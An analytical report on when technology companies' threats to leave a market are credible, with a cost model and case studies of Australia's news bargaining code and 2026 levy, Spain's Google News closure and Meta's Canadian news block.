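# Exit threats by technology companies and what they predict for frontier AI rules

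## What an exit threat is and when it is believable

An exit threat is a company's statement that it will leave a market, or withdraw something from it, if a government adopts or enforces a rule. Large technology companies sell much the same services in dozens of countries, each with its own rules, and a company that dislikes a rule can also obey it, lobby against it or challenge it in court. Companies have made exit threats over news links, encrypted messaging, data transfers and AI products. These threats now also bear on safety rules for frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators who hear an exit threat have to guess whether the company means it and what their jurisdiction would lose if the company followed through.

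### Four ways of leaving

A full exit ends all of a company's services in a jurisdiction. According to Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold in *AI regulation*, Google and Meta left China because they did not want to meet some of the Chinese government's requirements. A partial withdrawal removes one service or feature but keeps the rest of the business, as when Meta blocked news links in Canada and left Facebook running. A launch delay means releasing a product later in one jurisdiction than elsewhere, or never. For example, a company might release an AI assistant in the United States in spring and in Europe the following winter. Relocation moves headquarters, staff or computing equipment out of a jurisdiction, whether or not the company still sells there. Google did something close to this with Google Books when it scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law offers a fair-use defence,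 and let Europeans use the result.

People often confuse withdrawing a feature with leaving a country. Lancieri and colleagues, for example, list Russia, China, Spain, Australia and Canada together as places from which Google and Meta have pulled services, but in Spain and Canada the companies withdrew only news. Anyone who took the list at face value would conclude that big companies leave rich democracies fairly often, when they have mostly just withdrawn a feature.

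### The company's side

Whether a company would really go depends on four quantities. Let c be the cost of complying with the rule. Let k be the precedent cost, meaning what the company expects to lose elsewhere if its compliance in one country leads others to copy the rule. V is the profit from whatever the company would withdraw, and r stands for the further losses from leaving, such as customers who go to rivals and don't come back, broken contracts, or retaliation by the government. Leaving beats complying when

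c + k > V + r

This inequality is a simplification made for this report. It leaves out timing, uncertainty and half-measures, and no company will have figures this precise. But it lets us define a credible threat as one the company would be better off carrying out than dropping if the government did not give way.

V is easy to understate. A software company that stops selling in Belgium still pays nearly all of its engineers, so most of the revenue it loses there comes straight out of profit. (AI services fit this less neatly, because each answer costs money to produce.)

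As a hypothetical example, suppose obeying a law costs a company $100 million a year, and the company expects copies of the law abroad to cost it another $150 million. It could leave the country or drop only the feature the law regulates.

| Millions of dollars a year | Leave the whole market | Drop one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (c) | 100 | 100 |
| Precedent cost (k) | 150 | 150 |
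| Profit given up (V) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Further losses (r) | 200 | 30 |
| Total cost of complying (c + k) | 250 | 250 |
| Total cost of leaving (V + r) | 1,200 | 50 |

Leaving the country would cost the company $950 million a year more than complying, so a government that could see the figures would ignore the threat to leave. Fear of precedent could make that threat believable only if k rose above $1.1 billion, which is more than the company earns in the country. Dropping the feature would leave the company $200 million better off than complying, so it should carry out its threat to do so.

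That second result rests on the assumption that dropping the feature ends the obligation. If the law charged the company a share of its whole turnover in the country, the company would still owe the money after dropping the feature.

The calculation needs some adjustment for the other two kinds of exit. With a launch delay, V is only the profit from the months of waiting, which may be tiny for a product that has no users in the country yet. A company therefore loses little by threatening a delay or carrying it out. It is also hard to tell why a launch was delayed, since a company that needed six more months for translation can blame the regulator. With relocation, the company may keep all its customers, so V is close to zero and the cost of moving falls under r. Moving avoids the law only if the law applies to where the company works rather than where it sells.

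An exit threat is also more credible when the country is small. Suppose a company earns $50 million in a small country, would lose another $20 million by leaving, and would pay $30 million to comply. If the precedent cost is still $150 million, complying costs $180 million and leaving costs $70 million, so even a threat of full exit is credible. A small country that legislates first is the most exposed, because V is low and no other country has adopted the rule. Once a dozen others have adopted it, the company can no longer prevent the precedent, so k shrinks.

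### Precedent cost and the Brussels effect

Precedent cost is the hardest of the four terms for an outsider to estimate and the easiest for a company to exaggerate, but it is real. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how EU rules spread abroad without treaties or the help of other states, and "become entrenched in the legal frameworks of developed and developing markets alike". Sometimes companies apply the rules worldwide themselves. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple put the connector on iPhones everywhere from model 15 onwards, though it could have kept its own design outside Europe. In other cases governments copy the text. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) opposes the whole process, which it presents as partly coercive, and cites a description of countries from Colombia to South Korea to Bermuda as "falling in line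 with Europe". Whether governments copy the rules out of admiration or under pressure makes little difference to a company's estimate of k.

As Lancieri and colleagues summarise it, the effect requires a large jurisdiction with significant regulatory capacity to adopt a strict rule on something mostly inelastic and indivisible. Regulatory capacity is the ability to write, monitor and enforce rules, and *Even Giants* (2022) argues that market size gives a government little power without it. "Inelastic" means that what the rule governs cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go to another country. "Indivisible" means that it is impractical or too expensive for the company to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

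Most of these conditions also make leaving unattractive. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges that a firm might quit the EU over a strict rule, but notes that the profits it would forgo, the V term, grow with the size of the market. Because consumers are immobile, a firm can't escape the rule by relocating. Indivisibility, however, can make leaving more attractive. If a company can only sell one product worldwide, c is the cost of changing that product everywhere, and a sufficiently strict rule could make giving up Europe cheaper than complying. The Brussels effect requires V + r to exceed this larger c.

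Lynn, in *Why the EU should fear an exodus of Big Tech companies*, thinks this may not hold for much longer, because the EU is only 15% of world output, grows slowly, and keeps adding rules. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* points out that the EU is still the world's largest importer of digital services and that no alternative global standard exists. The second argument seems stronger. Fifteen percent of world output makes V very large, so a rule would have to be very expensive before a company preferred to leave. The same analysis notes, however, that Britain and the United States have deliberately taken a different approach to AI. If fewer countries copy the EU's rules, k falls and complying with them becomes less of a burden.

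### The government's side

A government facing an exit threat compares the value of the disputed provision (B) with the damage to the country if the company withdrew its service (D), weighted by the probability the government assigns to withdrawal (p). The government does best to concede when p × D is greater than B.

If the provision is worth 50 and withdrawal would do 400 of damage, the government should give way once it puts the chance of departure above one in eight. A threat can therefore succeed even when it fails the test of credibility, because the company doesn't have to be willing to leave as long as officials are unsure whether it would. They usually are unsure, since c, k and V come from the company's own accounts and officials have to guess at them.

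What each side gets if they reach no agreement is its outside option, and the better it is, the stronger that side's bargaining position. Good substitutes for a service affect both outside options at once. They make departure more costly for the company, which loses its customers to rivals, and less painful for the country, which has somewhere else to go. In early 2022 Meta's annual report warned, in Lynn's paraphrase, that rules on data transfers might force it to pull its operations from the EU. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, answered that "life would be very good without Facebook". He was claiming, in effect, that D was zero or less. Lynn's objection was that nothing as good might take Facebook's place. Meta stayed, so neither man's estimate of D met a test. (A risk warning to investors is also not quite a bargaining move, although the ministers treated it as one.)

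Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, model both sides in a single game. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, for a payoff of E, accept the loss, for a payoff of 0, or complain, which reduces whatever payoff she ends up with. If she complains, the government either restores what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government gains an extra L whenever she stays.

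They solve the game from the last move backwards and find that the government gives way only if E is above 0, meaning the citizen really would leave, and L is above 1, meaning her presence is worth more to the government than what it took. If the citizen is replaced by a company, E is (c + k) − (V + r), the gap between the two sides of the earlier inequality, apart from the choice of units. A credible exit option is thus necessary for influence but "not sufficient". A company may be serious about leaving and still get nothing, because the government can do without it.

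Nobody can bluff in this version because everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Clark and colleagues also consider a version in which the citizen is unsure of the government's payoffs, and she sometimes complains in vain. For a company's bluff to succeed, the government must instead be unsure of the company's payoffs.

### What a government is afraid of losing

The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can complain while staying or take their business elsewhere. An exit threat combines the two, because it is a complaint backed by the possibility of leaving. His original book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, treated leaving as generally easy unless loyalty held people back, but he later drew attention to cases where leaving is hard for other reasons. For a company,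 those reasons include its staff, contracts and users in the country.

Hirschman's 1978 essay traces how opinion about mobile wealth changed. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange because it let merchants move their money out of a ruler's reach, which forced rulers to govern more sensibly. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to a country, while "the proprietor of stock is properly a citizen of the world". By the 1970s, Hirschman thought, capital was more often fleeing from taxes on privilege and from social reform, and the threat of flight had become a way to veto both. A technology company's threat to leave can restrain a foolish law or kill a useful one, and the bargaining works the same way in either case.

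Hirschman also expected the threat of exit to be weakest in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners of capital feel they have nowhere else to go. There they concentrate on voice, meaning attempts to sway public opinion and policy. By that reasoning, a threat to leave the United States or the EU deserves more suspicion than the same threat against a small state, and heavy lobbying may suggest that the company does not expect to leave.

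The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business hardly needs to threaten governments. As Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains, Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) starts from the fact that governments in market economies cannot order companies to invest or hire, and can only offer inducements. Because unemployment and stagnation bring governments down, officials defer to business without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured". Lindblom's later article "The Market as Prison" describes this mechanism as automatic. As Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) explains, no party proposes to double the minimum wage overnight, because everyone expects lost jobs and capital flight to follow. Political scientists call this the structural power of business. Lindblom accepted the objection that business often loses, and later scholars have mostly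 stopped treating structural power as a constant, finding that it varies between periods, countries and individual firms.

It may also be the wrong kind of power for explaining technology companies' exit threats. Culpepper and Thelen (2019) note in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* that Google and Facebook employ relatively few people, and that nobody expects them to stop promoting their platforms because they dislike a regulation. Politicians fear their own voters, who use these services every day and would blame whoever took them away. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power. Uber used it by adding a tab to its app that let riders object to a proposed regulation with one tap.

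Users stop siding with a platform when they start to think as citizens instead of consumers, or when they find that the company's interests conflict with their own. Denmark's largest union paid for comic videos about Uber and tax evasion. The videos drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million, and Uber lost the political fight. Facebook spent $45 million on a campaign for its free, restricted internet service in India, but the telecoms regulator ruled against it. Airbnb did badly with city governments partly because its customers lived and voted elsewhere.

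Culpepper and Thelen offer these cases as illustrations and say that platform power is too recent for a systematic test. Still, they suggest that D will be large when the users are local voters, depend on the service, and trust the company. That trust can disappear quickly. In a poll of American adults in early 2018, just after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, 56% named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Courts and independent regulators are less exposed to angry users than legislators are, so the same threat should carry less weight with them.

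### The regulatory game

A government can respond to an exit threat. Lancieri and colleagues model the exchange as a game in three steps. First, the government decides whether to regulate, normally through a rule for conduct inside its own borders. The company then complies, withdraws, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with looser rules while still serving customers in the first country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The steps may repeat several times before the players settle into one of four results: no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

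Evasion is easy for digital services, which a company can supply from anywhere, and hard for companies with large physical assets that the state can seize. Even so, the three authors find it relatively rare, in part because companies foresee the third step. The United States took that step in 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in response to a court ruling that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. The act covers data held by American companies wherever it is stored. After a change like that, relocation no longer avoids c, and the company must again choose between compliance and real withdrawal.

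In the international version of the game, companies can also play governments against each other. A company moves to a country that keeps its rules light, as Ireland did within the EU, and shares some of the gains with that country. Neighbouring countries then match the offer. If rules differ enough between countries, adapting a product to each one becomes so expensive that a company may leave some of them altogether. But when scale matters a great deal, a company may prefer a single strict standard and lobby governments to agree on one. Big companies that complain about a rule are therefore sometimes objecting to having to follow different rules in different countries.

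The model has no separate move for threats, since its companies act only once the rule exists. A company that threatens to exit is trying to change the rule by announcing its response in advance. Governments can also announce in advance how they will respond to relocation. A legislature that writes its law to cover foreign conduct from the start removes relocation as a way to avoid the law before any company can threaten it.

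### Threats that nobody hears

Most exit threats that researchers can study are ones that newspapers reported, and these are not a random sample. Companies also make threats in private meetings, and officials rarely publish records of those meetings. Legislators also soften some laws before any company has said anything, because they guess how companies would react.

Clark and colleagues extend their game so that the government first decides whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on a citizen who could credibly leave never takes it, so she never complains and an observer sees no conflict. Open conflict occurs only when the citizen is weak or the government has misjudged what she wants. Scholars of war face the same difficulty, since every crisis they examine is one that deterrence failed to prevent. Powerful business owners may also choose to stay out of view. "To be, not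 to be seen" is the motto of the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40% of the country's stock market in the late 1990s.

A count of public threats will probably understate how much the possibility of exit shapes legislation, because the strongest companies may get their way without threatening publicly. It is also likely to overstate how often companies follow through, since a service that shuts down stays in the news for months, while a threat that a company quietly drops may go unrecorded.

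Governments are no easier to judge from the outside. East Germany's government looked secure and independent of its citizens until May 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and East Germans could leave. Within months it yielded to the crowds in Leipzig and East Berlin. A legislature that has never yielded to a company threatening to leave may be firm, or it may never have faced one that could afford to go.

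## Australia: search, news and a levy that withdrawal cannot avoid

In early 2021 Google and Facebook made exit threats over an Australian bill that would have forced them to pay publishers for news. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, then dropped the threat. Facebook blocked news and restored it once the government agreed to amend the bill. Three years later Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped renewing its deals with publishers. In August 2026 Parliament responded with a levy that a platform owes even if it carries no news.

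### The 2021 Code

The News Media Bargaining Code grew out of an inquiry by Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, which concluded in 2019 that publishers needed Google and Facebook far more than either company needed any one publisher. According to PPC Land's *Australia’s news tax on Google and Meta* (2026), no country had previously passed a law requiring platforms to negotiate with publishers.

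The Code's main obligations apply only to platforms the Treasurer has designated. A designated platform must bargain in good faith with any registered news business that asks. If they can't agree on a price, the dispute can go to an arbitration panel. Each side submits a single final offer, and the panel must pick one unless it finds both clearly contrary to the public interest.

This format, called final-offer arbitration, penalizes extreme bids. Suppose the panel thinks a publisher's news is worth A$10 million a year to the platform. If the publisher asks for A$20 million and the platform offers A$5 million, the platform should win because its offer is closer to the panel's figure. Had the publisher asked for A$14 million, its bid would have been closer and would have won.

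A platform that refuses to bargain risks a fine of A$10 million, three times the benefit it gained, or 10% of its Australian turnover, whichever is greatest. Google took in about A$4.8 billion in Australia in 2019, so its maximum fine would have been around A$480 million.

The Code also forbids a designated platform from favouring some news businesses over others because of the Code, so a platform could not drop only the publishers that demanded money, but it could drop all of them. The Express Tribune reported that Meta owes publishers nothing under the Code if it stops users from posting news. Facebook could therefore partially withdraw at little cost.

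### Google's threat to withdraw search

On 22 January 2021 Mel Silva, Google's managing director for Australia, told a Senate committee that the bill as drafted would leave the company no real choice but to stop offering search in the country. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied, "We don't respond to threats." Google was threatening only a partial withdrawal, since Gmail and YouTube would have stayed, but search was the core of its Australian business.

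Nobody knew what compliance would cost. Google said it earned only about A$10 million a year from advertisements shown beside news-related searches. The chairman of Nine, one of Australia's largest media companies, had suggested the platforms should pay publishers about A$600 million a year. Even A$600 million, split between two companies, was well below what Google could expect to lose by withdrawing search from a rich country where it handled about 95% of queries.

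The threat made more sense as a defence against precedent. Google's search engine depends on linking to other people's pages for free around the world, and Silva told the senators that paying for links would set an untenable precedent. If dozens of countries had copied the rule, the cost might have exceeded Google's Australian profit. But Google did not object to paying publishers as such. The day before Silva testified, it had agreed on a framework for paying French publishers under a copyright law.

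Microsoft then weakened Google's position. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke to Morrison, and on 3 February the company publicly endorsed the bill. It promised to invest in its search engine, Bing, and to help small businesses move their advertising there at no cost. It also said it would accept the same rules if the government designated it. Bing had less than 5% of the Australian market, and many users would have found it a poor replacement. Still, the offer meant that if Google left, Australia would have a major search engine and Google would lose its customers to a competitor with the money to keep them.

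In mid-February Google signed deals with Seven West Media, Nine and News Corp. Press reports put the Seven and Nine deals at roughly A$30 million a year each. Google kept Search available in Australia. It is hard to tell how much Microsoft's offer contributed, because the bill was about to pass anyway and Google had been negotiating with publishers for months.

Google avoided much of the precedent it feared by paying through News Showcase, a product in which publishers assemble panels of their own stories. This let Google say that it was licensing content for a new service and still linking to news for free. *Self-deprecating and inconsistent* (2024), from the University of Technology Sydney, calls this kind of arrangement "something of a sleight of hand". Google and Facebook each tied their payments to a particular news product instead of to the company as a whole. Publishers had little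 reason to care at the time what the product was called, but it mattered a great deal when Meta wanted to stop paying.

### Facebook's block

Facebook, by contrast, began restricting the sharing of news on 17 February 2021, the strongest action a company had yet taken against the bill (Smith, Wagner and Whitley, 2021, *Facebook blocks news in Australia rather than pay publishers*). Australians could no longer see or post news links, including links to foreign newspapers, and Australian publishers could not post to anyone.

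Facebook had much less to lose than Google. It said news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds. Users who could not find newspaper articles there could still see friends, groups and advertisements, so Facebook kept nearly all of its Australian business while it carried out its threat.

The block also hit pages unrelated to newspapers. The Verge's *Facebook's Australian media ban is taking down official government pages* listed the Bureau of Meteorology, Western Australia's fire and emergency department and Queensland Health among the agencies whose posts had disappeared. It was bushfire season in the west, and the country was days away from starting its COVID-19 vaccinations. Facebook blamed the bill's vague definition of news and quickly restored many of the official pages. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported whistleblowers' allegations that the company had deliberately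 blocked too much to gain leverage. Facebook denied this and said it had made technical mistakes.

Whatever the reason, losing these pages did Australia much more harm than losing news alone would have. It also made Facebook look reckless to people who might otherwise have sided with it, and newspapers abroad covered the block as an attack on a democracy. The company could have afforded to keep news off its service for much longer, but it would have faced the same anger in every other country considering a similar law.

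### What the amendments changed

The two sides reached an agreement on 23 February, and Facebook restored news over the following days. News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector* (2026) puts the length of the block at about a week. The government made four changes to the bill:

- Before designating a platform, the Treasurer must consider whether it has already contributed significantly to Australian news through commercial deals.
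- The Treasurer must give a platform at least a month's notice before designating it.
- A platform does not break the rule against favouring some publishers merely because its commercial deals pay them different amounts.
- The parties must try mediation, for up to two months, before they go to arbitration.

The first change helped the platforms most, because it let them avoid designation by signing enough deals with news businesses of their choice. The month's notice also gave Facebook time to remove news before any duty to bargain began. Facebook said afterwards that it could still decide whether news appeared on its service, so it would not automatically face a forced negotiation.

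Large publishers gained too, because a deal with News Corp or Nine was the quickest way for a platform to show a significant contribution. Small publishers did worse. They could not take a platform to arbitration unless the government had designated it, so platforms could decline to talk to them. Facebook refused to negotiate with SBS, a public broadcaster, and with *The Conversation*, a site that publishes articles by academics.

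Parliament passed the amended bill on 25 February with the arbitration system and the fines intact. Australia now had a law and the prospect of payments, though there was a good chance the law would never apply to Facebook. Whether this was a defeat for either side depends on whether the government mainly wanted publishers to get money or to have a right to demand it.

### Deals without a designation

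When the Treasury reviewed the Code in late 2022, it counted more than 30 agreements between the two platforms and news businesses, and judged that these agreements would probably not exist without the Code. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC while it designed the Code, has estimated their value at more than A$200 million a year. The contracts are confidential, so nobody outside the companies can check his figure.

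No Treasurer ever designated a platform, so the arbitration system worked only as a threat. That threat was effective for as long as Google and Facebook preferred paying news publishers to risking an arbitrator's award.

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals, most of which had run for three years, and would close Facebook News, the tab the deals were tied to. Sims described the decision as "Meta thumbing its nose at the Australian parliament", according to The Express Tribune. The government asked the Treasury and the ACCC for advice.

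Designating Meta was the obvious reply, but Meta could then have blocked news again. By 2024 it had shown that it would maintain such a block, since it had kept news off its services in Canada since August 2023 in response to the Online News Act. Swinburne's *Canada’s Online News Act may let Meta and Google decide the winners* (2023) explains that the Canadian law followed the Australian model. A Meta executive told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in mid-2024 that all options were on the table. Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, warned that Canadian outlets had received no money from Meta and had lost much of the traffic it used to send them. Designating Meta could have left Australian publishers in the same position.

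The government never used the power. The possibility of a second block seems to have helped Facebook more than the actual block in 2021, which ended with Facebook paying.

### The News Bargaining Incentive

The government's alternative was to stop making payment depend on whether a platform carried news. It announced the News Bargaining Incentive on 12 December 2024 and published a draft in April 2026. Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, and the law took effect on 27 August, according to the Australian Taxation Office's guidance, *News bargaining incentive*.

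The law imposes a yearly charge on companies that run a large social media or search service in Australia. The law firm JWS's summary of the bills as passed, *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), puts the threshold at an average of more than 5 million active Australian users a month for a social media service and more than 10 million for a search service. The company's corporate group must also earn more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn are expected to pay.

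The rate is 2.75% of that advertising revenue. Many news reports gave 2.5%, the rate in the bill as introduced. According to CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), the draft had proposed 2.25%, and a government amendment raised the rate to its final level on the day of passage. CCIA, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, among others, opposes the law.

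A company can reduce the charge to zero by paying publishers. Each dollar it spends with a large news business takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar spent with a small or medium one takes off A$2. To claim any reduction, it must have new spending with at least eight news groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. Stan (2026) points out in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* that the cap prevents a platform from offsetting the whole charge by paying one large publisher.

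Publishers fought over that cap. In early August the government cut it to about 17%, then restored it to 25% after Nine and News Corp complained that the lower figure undervalued the companies that employ the most journalists, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) reported. The same changes raised the minimum number of deals from six to eight, which pleased regional newspapers. Most of the last-minute amendments in 2026 favoured publishers, whereas those in 2021 had favoured a platform.

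The money the government collects from the levy goes to news businesses. A tenth goes to the national newswire, Australian Associated Press, and to grants for very small publishers (UTS, 2026). The rest goes to registered news companies according to how many editorial staff they employ. A platform that refuses to make deals with news businesses therefore still pays for Australian journalism, but has no say in who receives the money.

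### The bill for a platform with A$1 billion of advertising

A platform with A$1 billion of Australian digital advertising revenue would owe 2.75% of it, or A$27.5 million. Spending with any one news group can offset at most a quarter of that charge, or A$6.875 million. If the group is large, the platform reaches that limit by spending A$4.58 million with it.

Suppose the platform signs deals with three large groups, up to the cap. These deals cost A$13.75 million and reduce the charge by A$20.6 million. Deals with five small publishers, costing A$3.4 million in total, can offset the remaining A$6.9 million. The platform then owes no charge, having spent A$17.2 million on eight deals.

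Tax treatment widens the difference. The ATO says a company cannot deduct the charge from its taxable income, whereas AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) describes the deals as deductible. The last column below assumes the platform pays Australia's 30% company tax on its local profits.

| Platform's choice | Paid to publishers (A$m) | Charge (A$m) | Total (A$m) | Cost after tax (A$m) |
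|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry news, sign no deals | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Block news, sign no deals | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sign seven deals | 17.2 | 27.5 | 44.7 | 39.5 |
| Sign three large and five small publishers | 17.2 | 0 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Sign only small publishers, at least eight | 13.8 | 0 | 13.8 | 9.6 |

Making deals with a mix of publishers costs less than half as much as paying the charge, once tax is included. Stopping at seven deals is the worst choice, because the platform pays the publishers and still owes the full charge. This gives an eighth publisher some bargaining power, though the platform has plenty of others to choose from.

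Publishers as a group would get A$27.5 million if this platform refused all deals, but only A$17.2 million if it signed the eight. UTS notes that the law does not stop a publisher from collecting under a deal with one platform and also drawing on the charge paid by another. The industry has nevertheless mostly asked for deals, perhaps because a signed contract is more predictable than a yearly share of a fund that could be empty.

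### Why withdrawal no longer helps

Under the 2021 Code, Facebook could end its obligation by blocking news, which was worth very little to it. The first two rows of the table show that a platform that blocked news now would still owe the same A$27.5 million, and would also lose whatever value news has for its users. *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, the government's statement on the law's passage, presents this change as fixing a "loophole".

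The law's drafters can attach the charge to something a company can't cheaply stop doing. Platforms can drop news links and stay in Australia, but they can't stop selling advertising to Australians without leaving the market. A company could still escape the charge by leaving or by shrinking below the user or revenue thresholds, but either would mean abandoning most or all of its Australian business.

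For the platform with A$1 billion of revenue, leaving to save A$27.5 million would make sense only if its pre-tax profit were less than about 4 cents per dollar of advertising. Large advertising platforms normally make far more. Because the levy is a share of revenue, this break-even point is the same in countries of any size. This kind of levy therefore also protects small countries, which are otherwise the easiest to threaten.

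Fear of precedent could still give Meta a reason to leave Australia. Meta earned about US$160 billion from advertising worldwide in 2024, and an identical levy everywhere would cost it about US$4.4 billion a year. But leaving would save that money only if it deterred other governments, and Facebook's news block in Australia did not stop Canada from passing its own version of the 2021 Code.

The law also applies the tests to whole corporate groups and makes every company in a group liable for the charge, so a company cannot avoid it by moving advertising sales to a sister company. The tax commissioner can cancel the benefit of schemes designed to reduce the charge, including arrangements made as early as 1 January 2025.

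The law excludes search engines that rely solely or primarily on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but it still covers those that only use a model to summarise their results. UTS (2026) had already described the exclusion of AI providers such as ChatGPT from the April draft as highly significant. If ordinary search keeps turning into conversation with a chatbot, Google's main product could eventually fall outside the definition without anyone having planned to avoid the charge.

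A more basic limit is that the technique secures money but does not oblige a platform to carry news. JWS quotes a definition of eligible spending that includes payments to support the production of news, whether or not the articles appear on the platform. Meta could therefore sign eight deals, reduce its charge to zero and still keep every news link off Facebook. A government can charge a company whether or not it offers a particular service, but rules about how to run that service stop applying once the company withdraws it.

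### Meta's objections and the government's reply

Detaching the charge from news also gave Meta its best argument. In June 2026 the company called the draft a discriminatory tax on a handful of foreign companies, "with no credible connection to news" (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026). It said that publishers post on Facebook voluntarily because they gain readers, and cited a study it had commissioned from NERA Economic Consulting. It added that daily use of the Facebook News tab had fallen by more than 80% before the tab closed, and that Facebook's user numbers in Canada had risen after news disappeared.

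The figure for the tab is weak evidence of how much news people read elsewhere on Facebook. University of Canberra research cited in The Straits Times' *Meta lashes out at Australia’s bid to make tech giants pay publishers* (2026) found that more than half of Australians use social media as a source of news. The Canadian figures are better evidence that Meta can do without news. That would support Meta's claim that news is worth little to it, and would also explain why the government could not rely on a charge that Meta could avoid by removing news.

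Meta's complaint about the tax base had some effect. The April draft would have taxed a platform's total Australian revenue, but in August the government narrowed the base to digital advertising. The Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, said in an interview that the aim was to target the part of the business that uses news (Treasury Ministers, 2026). He also raised the rate to keep the total raised about the same. The changes probably increased the bill for companies like Meta, which earn nearly all their revenue from advertising.

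Meta also called the tax retroactive. The law applies from the 2025–26 financial year, but the charge is based on each company's own accounting year ending in that period, so a company with calendar-year accounts owes it on revenue from as early as January 2025. The government had announced the plan three weeks before then, without the final rate or rules. It says a deal counts for an accounting year only if it is final before that year ends, so a company with calendar-year accounts that signed no deals in 2025 seems to have no way to offset its first charge.

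The trade complaint is more serious. Meta said the levy "plainly violates" the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States, which promises American companies treatment no worse than their Australian peers receive (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). No Australian company is on the list, although the thresholds don't mention nationality and TikTok's inclusion shows that size matters as well as origin.

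CCIA's second argument looks harder to answer. The agreement restricts governments from making a benefit, such as tax relief, conditional on buying domestic content, and the offset rewards only spending on Australian news businesses. No tribunal has ruled on either argument. Companies cannot sue Australia under the agreement, so Meta needs the US government to take up its case.

Mulino replied that the government wants commercial deals and that the charge "is not intended to raise revenue". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had argued in April that a large multinational should not be able to take journalists' work and profit from it without compensation. Neither statement addresses the legal complaint. The government still went ahead, with a higher rate than the one Meta had objected to.

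### Washington and the platforms since August

Meta once relied on blocking news, but in its June statements it relied on the prospect of US retaliation. Meta risks almost nothing with this threat, since it would keep selling advertising in Australia while tariffs fell on Australian exporters. However, Meta can't carry out the threat itself, because the decision belongs to the US government, which has its own priorities.

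A White House spokesperson told AdNews that President Trump would defend American technology companies from digital services taxes and "other forms of foreign extortion". Trade relations were already poor. In July the United States had raised tariffs on a range of countries over claims of forced labour, and Australia's trade minister called the increases "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026). Parliament passed the levy four weeks later.

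American pressure did not stop the law, but it may have shaped it. Researchers at UTS, who had long favoured a simpler tax on platforms with no deals attached, suspect that the government kept the link to the old Code partly because of trade considerations.

After the vote, CCIA urged American policymakers to prepare trade remedies, and NetChoice, another technology trade group, called for an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. USTR's announcements between 9 and 25 September include a request for comments on foreign trade barriers, but no case about the levy. In November USTR (2026) announced Section 301 findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity.

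When UTS wrote a week after the vote, the platforms had not yet shown whether they would sign deals, pay the charge or do some of each. They have little reason to hurry, because companies with calendar-year accounts have until 31 December 2026 to finalise deals that count against this year's charge.

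## Spain and Canada: news services withdrawn for years

Facebook blocked news in Australia for only about a week, but Google kept Google News closed in Spain for seven and a half years, and Meta has kept news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023. Each company stayed in the country and kept selling advertising there, so the withdrawals were partial, but they lasted long enough for researchers to measure some of what each side lost.

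### Spain's compulsory fee

In 2014 Spain changed its copyright law to require news aggregators to pay publishers a fee for showing extracts from their articles. An aggregator is a site such as Google News that gathers headlines and short extracts from many newspapers and links to the full stories. Publishers could not waive the fee, even if they wanted the traffic more than the money.

Germany had given its publishers a similar right a year earlier, but let them license their extracts for free. When Google said it would stop showing extracts from publishers that demanded payment, most of them soon let it use their extracts for free. Google could not get the same deal in Spain, because publishers there had no power to waive payment.

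Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014, shortly before the fee took effect. It had good reason to do so. The service carried no advertisements, so Google gave up little revenue, and its search engine went on linking to Spanish newspapers. Paying would also have set a precedent while other European governments were considering similar laws.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) used the closure as a natural experiment in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*. Their data came from more than 100,000 people in Spain who browsed with Microsoft products and had agreed to share their records (Copyright Evidence, *Athey, Mobius and Pal (2017)*). They compared people who had used Google News with a synthetic control group assembled from similar people who had not.

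After the closure, former Google News users read about 20% less news overall and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. The first figure is larger because it includes the pages they used to view on Google News itself. Visits to newspapers should have risen if Google News had mainly drawn readers away from them, as many publishers believed it did.

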